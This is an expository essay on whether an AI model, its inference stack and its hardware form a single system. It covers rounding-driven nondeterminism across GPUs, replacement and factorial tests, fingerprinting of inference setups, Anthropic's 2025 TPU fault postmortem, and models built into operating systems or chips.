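# Whether an AI system and its hardware form a single system: what the claim means and how to test it

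## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A claim of unity is the statement that an AI model, its operating system and its hardware are one system. Taalas, a Toronto company that builds chips around single models, puts the words *The Model is The Computer* at the top of its website. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) describes a kind of computation whose processes are "inseparable from the physical substrate that implements and executes them".

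The two claims sound alike but have very different consequences. The model in Taalas' first chip is published, and anyone can still download it as a file, so someone could study the model apart from the chip, or scrap the chip and keep the model. Neither is possible with the knowledge Ororbia and Friston describe, which ceases to exist when the device holding it fails. Whether an AI system and its hardware form a single system therefore depends on which claim the speaker is making, and evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

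*Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a new chip, divides a model into its architecture, meaning the structure of the computation it performs, and its weights, the numbers that training produces. On an ordinary computer, the weights are stored in a file that people can copy and share. The inference stack is everything between the weights and the chip.

### The layers beneath a prompt

Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, which it did not. Many steps must take place before an answer appears.

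The question goes to the inference engine, the program that runs a trained model. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) describes how the engine, on starting up, loads the model onto the chosen hardware and opens a port for requests. The engine splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. According to *EdgeALM* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model then processes the whole question in parallel, keeps the intermediate results, and produces its answer one token at a time, with a pass through all the weights for every new token. The weights are some seven billion numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, but only once something else has carried out the multiplications.

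The engine passes those multiplications to a library of numerical routines. One routine multiplies matrices, and another computes attention, which relates each token to the tokens before it. A compiler may translate the routines into code for a particular chip. The driver then sends commands and data to the chip. The operating system gives the engine memory, processor time and access to files and the network, and it controls which programs may use the chip. The firmware sits below the operating system. It is software that the manufacturer stores in the device, and it starts the chip and usually controls its clock speed and temperature limits. The chip does the arithmetic, the results pass back up to the engine, and the engine picks "Yes" or "No".

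Other researchers divide systems into layers differently. Yang and colleagues count a compiler and a runtime as separate layers, while *Beyond Microservices* (2026) uses six layers, from infrastructure to interface. The number of layers is partly a matter of convention, and using fewer layers can make a system look more unified.

People often exchange some of these layers. A new version of the weights can replace the old one if the architecture is the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) counted 200 inference engines and similar services, including 121 libraries that users can host themselves. Numerical routines can also be exchanged, but less freely. Wimbauer and colleagues worked with four engines, six attention routines and three types of Nvidia graphics chip (GPU). Only 30 of the 72 combinations were valid, because no engine supports every routine.

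The lower layers are harder to replace. A driver normally comes from the chip's maker and works only with that maker's chips. The operating system can be replaced if a driver exists for the new one. Firmware is often the hardest layer to replace, because many devices run only versions signed by the manufacturer. The chip is easy to swap for another of the same type, but harder to swap for one of a different make. On a sealed consumer device, the owner may be unable to replace anything, even though the manufacturer could replace all of it.

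The instruction set, the fixed list of operations that a processor makes available to software, makes this possible. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls it the boundary between software and hardware. A program specifies which operations to carry out, in what order, and how the results of some feed into others. Two chips can differ in speed, size and internal design and still run the same program if both implement the same instruction set.

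Engineers choose where to draw the boundary between software and hardware. Yang and colleagues designed an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic. Its unusually large instructions handle data movements that software would ordinarily arrange step by step. *Exstill* goes much further and fixes a whole architecture in silicon, so the user has nothing to program: "tokens go in and tokens come out". The engine and the library of routines are no longer separate parts. The weights can still be loaded, however, so a new model with the same architecture needs only a new training run.

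The instruction set also guarantees only what each operation does, not the order in which a routine adds a long column of numbers. In limited-precision arithmetic, that order affects the last digits, though usually nobody notices. Wimbauer and colleagues give an example in which ten thousand small products sum to exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

### Five readings

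The claim of unity has at least five readings.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint product | Makers design, sell and update the parts together | Contracts, release notes, update channels |
| Dependence | The outputs change when the machine changes | Running the same weights on two machines |
| Fixed model | The weights are part of a chip or locked to one device | Trying to load other weights, or to run these ones elsewhere |
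| Inseparable | No other device can reproduce the behaviour within a stated tolerance | A transfer attempt with full access and serious effort |
| One individual | Machine and model together are the single thing that speaks, acts or thinks | A criterion for what counts as a part, plus evidence that the parts meet it |

The joint-product reading is the weakest and probably the most common in industry. AMD (2026), announcing its agreement to buy Taalas, described its own processors, servers and software as a "full-stack AI platform". Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, a roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, write that the trajectories of AI and hardware "have become inseparably intertwined". They also write that model research and hardware development are too decoupled today, with models changing in months and chips over years. "Inseparably" here describes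 two industries that depend on each other. Although it sounds like the fourth reading, it implies nothing about whether a given model could run on a different chip.

Selling a model and its hardware as one product does not necessarily show that the model depends on that particular hardware. Suppose a company sells a model preinstalled on a server with an Nvidia L4 chip and updates the two together. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports that L4 chips rented from two suppliers, RunPod and Google, gave results identical bit for bit. If that holds for the company's software too, a customer could move the model to another firm's L4 server and see no difference in its output. This finding covers only one type of chip. Tests on two larger types, the H100 and H200, compared only the model's predictions and not the underlying probabilities.

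A model's output can also depend on its stack without the model being fixed to one machine. Wimbauer and colleagues ran the World Cup question through three stacks with the same Qwen model and always took the most probable answer. With the engine SGLang, an attention routine called FlashAttention and an A100, the model gave "No" a probability of 0.62. With SGLang, a different routine and an H100, "Yes" and "No" tied at 0.50. When only the engine changed, from SGLang to TensorRT-LLM, "Yes" rose to 0.56. So whether the model answered correctly depended on the stack. Yet the weights were not tied to any of these machines, since the same model ran on all of them.

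Taalas' product is an example of a model that is fixed in its hardware but not inseparable from it. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic describes a chip with the open model Llama 3.1 8B wired into it, in a compressed form that loses some quality compared with GPU versions. The copy in the chip cannot leave it, but the chip does digital arithmetic on known numbers, so another digital machine given the same compressed numbers could in principle do the same arithmetic.

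Showing that a system is inseparable from its hardware does not by itself show that the two form one individual. Suppose a hearing aid has an analogue circuit that has learned to suppress wind noise by using its own manufacturing defects, so that its settings are useless in any other hearing aid. The settings would be inseparable from the circuit, but hardly anyone would conclude that the hearing aid is somebody, or even that it acts.

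A reading in the table does not necessarily presuppose the ones above it. Dependence occurs even in servers assembled from unrelated firms' parts. Similarly, someone who regards a kitchen voice assistant and its device as one companion may still think it can be copied. Evidence against inseparability therefore has little effect on the one-individual reading.

### Older versions of the question

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a version of this argument in 1967, when he argued against identifying pain with a particular state of the brain. If pain were such a state, every creature that can feel pain, from mammals to octopuses, would have to share it, which he thought very unlikely. He proposed instead that "being capable of feeling pain *is* possessing an appropriate kind of Functional Organization" (quoted in Kleiner). The view that quite different physical things can have the same mental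 state is called multiple realizability.

Putnam's idea favours separation, because if the organisation is what counts, the material is replaceable in principle. But it doesn't settle whether a particular chip has the right organisation, or whether two chips match closely enough for some purpose. Those questions have to be tested. Putnam also added an often forgotten condition that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have the organisation in question on their own. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain. The condition also bears on the fifth reading, because if an accelerator running a model had the relevant organisation by itself, the device around it would not count as a further subject.

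The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon offered a more practical tool in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that people can understand complicated systems because many of them are nearly decomposable. *Complex systems* (2011) describes a fully decomposable system as one that behaves as the sum of its parts, each doing what it would do alone. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts behave almost independently over short periods, and over long periods each depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Simon's example is heat in an insulated building, where temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles of one room and slowly between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour, one can ignore the other rooms, and to predict it over a week, one needs only their average temperatures.

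An ordinary AI server seems to fit this description fairly well. The engine depends on how much memory the chip has and which operations it supports, but on almost nothing else about the chip. The instruction set is designed to keep the engine independent of those other details.

However, *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that the 1962 essay has no account of non-linear systems, in which small initial differences grow into large ones. This can happen in language models. A rounding difference in the seventh decimal place can tip a close choice between two tokens, and the model then continues from a different sentence. Whether the system is nearly decomposable therefore depends on what one measures. The exact text may depend on fine details of the chip while the share of correct answers hardly changes.

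In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test for whether something is a component of a system, which he calls mutual manipulability. The component must lie within the system, changing the component must change what the system does, and changing what the system does must change the component. By this test, even if the chip influences the answer, that influence alone does not make the chip part of the system that answers.

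Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a related objection to philosophers who count a person's notebook as part of that person's memory. They call it a fallacy to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, but the bending happens only in the strip.

Craver's criterion may not settle the matter for machines. A hot room makes a chip slow down, and a busy chip warms the room, so the influence runs both ways. The requirement that a component lie within the system excludes the air, but it assumes the boundary that a claim of unity is supposed to establish. Adams and Aizawa's warning still applies in any case. No measurement of how strongly the hardware affects the outputs will show, without a further premise, that the hardware is part of the one who speaks.

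### The replacement test

The other readings can be tested more directly with the replacement test, which changes one part, holds the others fixed, and measures how much behaviour changes. The measurements throughout Verma's book *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) follow this pattern.

The test needs a standard for "the same behaviour", because many systems do not repeat themselves exactly even when nobody touches them. Call the two devices h and k. Let D(h, k) be the measured difference between the model's behaviour on h and on k, for example the share of prompts that produce a different text. Let T(h) be the difference that appears between repeated runs on h alone. The model is portable from h to k if

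D(h, k) ≤ T(h).

One of Verma's results shows why the repeated runs matter. He changed only the attention routine within a single inference engine, and the text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. He swapped a routine rather than a device, but the same reasoning applies. This figure alone doesn't show how many of those texts would have changed anyway. If reruns with the same routine differed on, say, 2 percent of prompts, the model would fail the test between those routines, but if they differed on 60 percent, it would pass.

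The result also depends on what the tester compares. Verma separates three requirements that people often confuse: byte-identical replay, stable results on each task, and stable averages. A company that has to reconstruct a disputed conversation may need the first, while a buyer comparing products probably needs only the last. A claim that a model is inseparable from its device is incomplete unless it specifies the measure and how much variation is acceptable.

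The definition has two slightly awkward consequences. First, if device h is perfectly repeatable, T(h) is zero, and a single changed comma counts as a failure. The tester then has to pick a coarser measure or justify a wider tolerance on other grounds. Second, portability can hold in one direction but not the other. If h is erratic and k is steady, a model may pass the test from h to k and fail it from k to h.

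Holding everything else fixed is hard. Verma tested one model on a set of school mathematics problems, and it got 0.08 percent correct with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. If two machines had different default limits, a careless tester would mistake the resulting difference in scores for an effect of the hardware.

Sometimes one part cannot be changed without changing another. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five ways of running a model on the same hardware. In one comparison, two of them share the same model object in memory, so any difference must come from the extra software around it. But the program Ollama loads its own converted copy of the weights. The paper treats this conversion as part of what a user of Ollama accepts. That is reasonable for someone choosing software, but someone asking which layer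 caused a difference has two layers changing at once. The first two World Cup runs have the same problem, since they differ in both the routine and the GPU.

If a system does worse after a single chip replacement, an evaluator can't tell whether the new chip is bad or just a bad match for the model. Telling these apart takes at least two models and two chips. In an invented example, a company sells a sealed home-care device that listens in the flat of someone who lives alone and decides whether to call for help. The company claims that the model and chip form a single system. An evaluator persuades the company to build all four combinations of two models and two chips, then plays each one a set of recordings, half of them of emergencies. The score is the percentage of correct decisions, so random guessing would score about 50.

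| | Separable case | Matched case |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 on chip 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Model 1 on chip 2 | 89 | 52 |
| Model 2 on chip 1 | 70 | 50 |
| Model 2 on chip 2 | 69 | 88 |
| Interaction | 0 | 76 |

The last row is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of changing the chip depends on which model is running. In the separable case it is 90 − 89 − 70 + 69 = 0. Moving to chip 2 lowers either model's score by 1 point, and model 2 scores 20 points lower than model 1 on either chip, so one can describe each part without mentioning the other. In the matched case the interaction is 90 − 52 − 50 + 88 = 76. Moving to chip 2 lowers model 1's score by 38 points and raises model 2's by 38, and each model works only on its own chip.

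This would not show up in averages. In the matched case both chips average 70, and the models average 71 and 69, so someone who looked only at averages would conclude that neither part makes much difference. The household can tell even less, because it owns only one combination, model 1 on chip 1, which scores 90 in both cases.

This illustration uses a standard factorial design, the kind agronomists use to find out whether a fertiliser helps one variety of wheat more than another. An interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than any one of them. If each score varies independently by about one point between runs, the interaction varies by about two. A result of 76 is then far beyond noise, while a result of 3 would be weak evidence of an interaction.

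The design also guards against the common mistake of testing only one model and concluding that it belongs to a particular chip. Suppose model 1 had scored 90 on chip 1 and 52 on chip 2, and model 2 had scored 88 and 50. Both models score 38 points lower on chip 2, so the interaction is 90 − 52 − 88 + 50 = 0. Chip 2 runs both models worse, perhaps because its driver is poor.

### When a transfer fails

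Even a large interaction shows only that the models, in their present form, do not work on each other's chips. The company may have compressed each model for one chip and never prepared a version for the other. Inseparability would cause a transfer to fail, but so would several more mundane problems, which are far more common.

One reason a model may not run on a platform is that no one has done the work to support it. Yang and colleagues describe Kimi-Audio, a speech model with 13 billion parameters whose official roadmap excludes every platform that does not run CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Even vLLM, a widely used inference engine, took nearly a year after the first request to support it, and then only for understanding speech, not producing it. During that year, an observer could have correctly said that the model did not run on vLLM, but would have been wrong to infer anything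 about the model's nature from that.

Yang and colleagues then did much of the missing work by compressing the weights to four bits each and building an accelerator on a reconfigurable chip. The accelerator runs audio models of up to 13 billion parameters in 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas the official release of Kimi-Audio requires 48 gigabytes. On spoken question-and-answer tests, the compressed Kimi-Audio averaged 69.22, compared with 70.74 for the original. Whether the compressed version counts as the same model depends on how much difference is tolerated, and setting that limit would require repeated runs of the original.

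Adapting models to new hardware is becoming routine. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that identify the support a model lacks on a new accelerator, patch the code and check that the results are correct. As such tools get cheaper, the fact that nobody has moved a model should become weaker evidence that it is tied to its hardware.

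Secrecy is another obstacle. *FlexServe* (2026) describes a system for running language models securely on mobile devices. The maker of its test board supplies a closed program that runs whole models on the neural chip and allows no changes. The developers bypassed this program with help from volunteers who had reverse engineered how to operate the chip. Before that reverse engineering, the chip and its software would have looked like a single unit to anyone outside the company.

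It helps to distinguish three statements. The first, that a model "has not been moved", describes its history, and a missing driver or a lack of interest is enough to explain it. The second, that a model "may not be moved", concerns permission. A licence or a technical lock can forbid the transfer. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes weights that anyone can copy but that are useless without authorised hardware, and a stricter arrangement in which the weights run correctly only on a chip with a particular physical fingerprint. Such locks can be very effective against a thief, but anyone who holds the keys, or kept the original weights before locking them, can still run the model elsewhere.

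The fourth reading needs the much stronger claim that a model "cannot be moved". This means that a competent team with the weights, the documentation, permission and enough time would still fail to reproduce the behaviour within the stated tolerance. Each failed attempt adds only a little evidence for this, since the next team might be better. An explanation of why the transfer must fail would be stronger evidence. It would identify some property of the individual device that the learning process used and that nobody can measure well enough to copy, as in what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation.

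## The same model on different machines

Dependence, the second reading, is a much weaker claim than inseparability. It requires only that a model's outputs change when the machine changes. This happens often, even when both machines hold identical weights, because computers round their results. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines.

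Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in one of two orders. Both orders are valid, but they give different results. If the chip starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real chips do the same thing in binary. Many language models run in BF16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. FP32 takes twice the memory and keeps 24 binary digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. The two BF16 results differ in the last digit, while the FP32 results agree.

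A language model adds up thousands of products for nearly every number it computes. To do this quickly, a GPU splits each sum into pieces, works on them at the same time and combines the results. The best split depends on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest arrangement on three types of Nvidia GPU. The result was the same on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the result changed for one of the nine. The matrix units, the parts of the GPU that usually do this work, also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways Nvidia does not document.

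### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because one token is usually far more probable than the rest. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities of the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. At the median position, the first was at least fifty times as probable as the second. But at about one position in a hundred, it was less than about 11 percent more probable. Switching to another type of GPU in BF16 typically changed the ratio by 6 or 7 percent. The top token changes when the shift favors the second token and is large enough to make it the more probable one.

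This is unlikely for any single token, but answers are long. If each token has a probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens changes somewhere with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L.

These measurements imply that p is roughly 0.003, which gives a 300-token answer a 59 percent chance of changing and a 1,000-token answer a 95 percent chance. The formula is crude because it treats every token as an independent draw. It typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence that Cooper and colleagues found.

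A single changed token can change the rest of an answer. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent compared with 46.64 percent for "know".

The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero, where the engine always takes the most probable token and many people expect repeatable answers. They used 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, accuracy on the competition mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems.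 On the 500 problems of MATH500, over 90 percent of the examples diverged somewhere, but the standard deviation of the model's accuracy was about 1 point.

Computing in FP32 reduced the share of diverging examples on MATH500 to 2.2 percent. According to Cooper and colleagues, rounding ten times more finely makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that switching number formats also changes the output. "The same weights at temperature zero" is therefore still an incomplete description of what a machine is running.

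### How much comes from batching

Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size as well as the GPUs. Batch size is the number of requests a server processes together, and it changes with demand regardless of which chip the server uses. The routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, shows that the variation users notice in a model's answers comes from changing batch size. The common explanation, that a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since the same multiplication repeated a thousand times on one GPU gives identical bits. The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different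 answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", and further splits followed. The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so at least 92 percent of all pairs of answers differed.

When the developers switched to batch-invariant routines, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. They deal only with batching, and Thinking Machines notes that another type of GPU may still return different numbers.

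Cooper and colleagues measured the two effects separately, with three models and four tests on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The text differed between at least one pair of GPU types for 31 to 100 percent of problems. On a single GPU, changing which requests shared a batch altered the text in 0 to 25 percent of comparisons. The two figures are not quite comparable, because each problem has three chances to differ in the first and only one in the second. Hardware still seems to have mattered more than batching in this experiment. That may not hold on a busy public server, where the batch size also varies constantly, and the Feynman answers suggest that batching alone can change nearly everything. There is probably no general answer to how much of the variation comes from hardware.

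The replacement test compares the change between devices with the variation on one device, so making the server steadier makes the model look more closely tied to its chip, even though the tie hasn't changed. On the ordinary server in the Feynman experiment, at least 92 percent of pairs already differ, so a new GPU could raise that figure by at most eight points. With batch-invariant routines, any change on a new GPU counts as a failure.

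Some apparent hardware effects come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2, one of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested, includes the current date. If a series of tests ran past midnight, the later GPUs received a slightly different prompt. This alone made up to 37.6 percent of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs in runs that would otherwise have matched, so the researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure hardware effects.

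They then removed most of the real hardware effect too. They wrote multiplication routines in which the shape of the matrices alone determines the order of addition. The routines use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, whose rounding follows a published standard, instead of its fast matrix units. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, all three types of GPU then produced the same text for every problem. In the other combination, one problem (0.08 percent) differed because the attention routine still added in its own order on the H100. So most of the dependence on hardware arose because software can order its sums differently on each chip, and new software could remove it. Whether this also works between chips from different makers is still an open problem.

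### Recognising a machine by its answers

Without such routines, the differences between machines are regular enough for an outsider to exploit. A customer who pays for a model running on an H100 normally cannot check that the provider is using one. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the hardware from the model's outputs. For image classifiers, they altered pictures until the classifier was so close to switching labels that it returned "frog" in one number format and "plane" in another. This method did not suit language models, so they had the model produce random words and trained a classifier on the bit patterns in its output probabilities.

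When the testers knew the model and could run it themselves, they told GPUs apart with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy. When they could reach it only through a provider's interface, they were at best about three times as accurate as guessing. They could not tell the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, because both carry out the calculations in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues needed the output probabilities, which many chat services do not show, but Wimbauer and colleagues used only the model's text. They sent almost 7,000 prompts to each of their 30 combinations of engine, attention routine and GPU. Most were yes/no questions like the one about the World Cup. Others asked the model to recall a rare string of characters, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times. They then trained a classifier to match answers to components.

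| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention routine | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

At temperature zero the classifier identified every component correctly, with as few as 113 well-chosen prompts. The perfect score is a little less surprising because the classifier was trained on the same 30 systems, which give the same answers each time at temperature zero, so it only had to match familiar patterns. At higher temperatures the engine picks tokens partly at random, which makes the patterns less distinct, even with 50 answers to each prompt.

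The method also has requirements that a customer may not be able to meet. The tester must know the model and the operator's standing instructions to it, and must have a copy of every candidate system to train on, which rules out the private systems of the largest AI companies. Wimbauer and colleagues also kept each prompt at a fixed place in its batch. When they tested with a batch size that the classifier had not seen, it identified the GPU 97 percent of the time with one model but only 68 percent with another. A buyer who wants proof would do better with attestation, a signed report from the chip.

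The classifier identifies the type of GPU, not the individual card. Anyone who claims that a model is bound to one particular device would have to find a difference between two devices of the same design, and these experiments didn't test for one.

### When the words change and the scores do not

People who choose a model by its test results may not care whether its wording changes. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied how much the settings around a model, such as prompts and token limits, affect its scores. They preregistered their questions and decision rules before the main tests. They ran a small model tuned on ageing research, with 1.7 billion parameters, on an RTX 5090 and repeated the procedure on an RTX PRO 6000. On the second GPU, 58 percent of the model's token sequences changed, but the study's verdicts stayed the same. Both runs used temperature zero and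 batch-invariant routines, so batching should not explain the changes.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one small model and two GPUs of the same architecture, and Xu and Chen described the results without testing them against a limit set in advance. A large reasoning model moved between chips from two manufacturers could do worse.

Scores should vary less than wording, though, because two differently worded solutions can reach the same result, and changes in the results tend to cancel out. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions on two GPUs and gets 700 right on each, but 30 of the answers it got right on the first GPU are wrong on the second, and 30 it got wrong are right. The score is the same, but 60 people would have received a different verdict on their question, which matters if one of them was asking whether two medicines are safe together.

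### Faults on one kind of chip

A software fault that occurs on only one kind of chip can ruin a few answers completely, whereas rounding disturbs many answers slightly. In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aimed for the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults, two of which occurred only on TPUs.

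The fault that was not specific to TPUs was in the routing. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 percent, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users sent to one of these servers tended to be sent there again, so some had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took two more weeks to reach every platform.

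On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic withdrew the change.

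The remaining fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, and the compiler had moved some operations to FP32 to save time. Operations that should have produced the same top token then produced different ones, and the most probable token was dropped from consideration. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had been hiding another compiler bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

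The fault was very hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that went wrong on TPUs but ran correctly on ordinary processors. They confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there on 4 September. User reports then suggested that Opus 3 was also affected, and Anthropic added it to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as well. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

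Anthropic reported that its evaluations missed the problems users were complaining about, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the tests were noisy. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The growing number of complaints led Anthropic to investigate, and specific examples from users helped isolate the faults.

The compiler bug was fixed by changing code, and the model stayed on the same kind of chip. Still, the bug looks a lot like an interaction between model and chip, because it occurred only on a particular kind of chip with particular models and batch sizes. Someone who saw only the TPU servers might have concluded that Haiku 3.5 and the TPU were incompatible.

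### Tokens, scores and rare failures

A model's dependence on its machine is therefore measurable, but it does not show that the two are inseparable. The tolerance determines how serious the dependence is.

If the test requires identical tokens, ordinary GPUs of different types fail to match each other most of the time. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that avoid this failure. The routines give the GPUs a new, shared behaviour rather than making an H100 reproduce what an A100 used to do, but the old behaviour seems to be reproducible as well. Cooper and colleagues describe a system called Hawkeye that imitates the undocumented rounding of Nvidia's matrix units on an ordinary processor, at roughly a tenth of the speed. That slowdown is a serious problem for a company serving millions of users but a minor one for an investigator who needs to replay a single conversation.

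If the tolerance is set on test scores, a model moved between GPUs will probably stay within it, provided the test is large. On a 30-problem test, the same move can look like a major change in ability.

Rare failures are harder to detect because they may barely change a model's score. Suppose a fault on one platform ruins one answer in a thousand. A test with 500 questions has a 61 percent chance of containing no ruined answers. If it contains one, the score falls by at most 0.2 points, well within the 1-point variation that Yuan and colleagues found on MATH500. A tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The tester must also recognise it, which is easy if the fault puts Thai characters in an English answer but harder if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

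A model in a home-care device that listens for emergencies could score 90 on either of two chips, yet on one of them miss every fall that happens while the television is on. The person living with that device would hardly agree that the two devices behave alike. In that case the tolerance should apply to missed emergencies, and the company should set it before seeing any results.

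## Models built into an operating system, a device or a chip

In the experiments so far, the model was a file that testers could load on any machine with enough memory. Customers often get a model in a less portable form, as a feature of an operating system, a device's voice interface or the circuitry of a chip. Nearly all these products fit the joint-product reading, but far fewer fit the fixed-model reading, which requires weights built into a chip or locked to one device.

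### Operating systems

An operating system can offer a model as a service. To summarise a message, an email program might send the text to the operating system, which would pass it to whichever model the manufacturer has installed and return the summary. The system manages the model much as it would a spelling checker. It starts the model, gives it memory and can replace it in an update without any change to the email program. A much stronger claim is that the model does the operating system's own work, such as deciding which program runs next or keeping track of files.

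*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) proposes, as an analogy, the stronger idea that the language model is the operating system. It compares the model to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware. The context window (the text a model can take into account at once) corresponds to memory, and agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps) correspond to applications.

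*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running agents that gives the model a smaller role. The ordinary kernel keeps its usual work, while a second "AIOS kernel" handles requests from agents and goes through the ordinary kernel to use the hardware.

When an agent has to book a flight and enter it in a calendar, the AIOS kernel splits the job into calls that generate text, read or write memory, store files or run a tool. A scheduler queues the calls and handles them either in order of arrival or in turns, as ordinary operating systems have done for decades. Taking turns means interrupting the model mid-answer, so the system saves the text generated so far and continues from it later. When an agent's history fills 80 percent of its share of memory, the system moves the least-used entries to disk.

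All of this is conventional code. The only learned part is the model that generates the text, which Mei and colleagues treat as a core, like a processor core. The system can use GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok over the internet, or an open model on the local machine, through a common interface. Agents ran up to 2.1 times faster because the system managed their requests better, which did not require tying the model more closely to the machine. The model is one of the easiest parts of the system to replace, despite the name AIOS. *LiteCUA* (2025) reports that a similar system, UFO2, runs inside Windows.

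In *NeuralOS*, Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate a Linux desktop by predicting the next screen image from the user's mouse and keyboard input. One network tracks the state of the computer, such as which windows are open, and another draws the screen. No hand-written kernel or application decides what appears. The training data was about 122,000 half-minute recordings of a real desktop with four applications.

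People who watched clips of up to 20 seconds were only slightly better than chance at telling the imitation from the real desktop. The cursor appeared within about two pixels of the right place. Larger changes, such as a program opening, were harder to reproduce. Rivard and colleagues sorted them into 73 kinds, and the network produced the right kind 37.7 percent of the time. Always guessing the same kind would have scored 1.4 percent. Some of the errors were probably correct changes that came slightly too early or late, since the time real programs take to open also varies.

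On an ordinary computer, creating a folder makes an entry on a disk. NeuralOS, which replaces the operating system with a learned one, has no disk of its own, so a folder exists only as long as the network's internal state preserves some trace of it. Another test checked whether a folder would persist. The testers created one, closed the file manager and reopened it 256 frames later, about 17 seconds at the speed of the recordings. The folder was there in 62 percent of these trials. When they had not created a folder, one appeared in 2 percent of trials. This is impressive for a network trained on gaps of only 8 frames, but NeuralOS is too unreliable for storing files that people need to keep.

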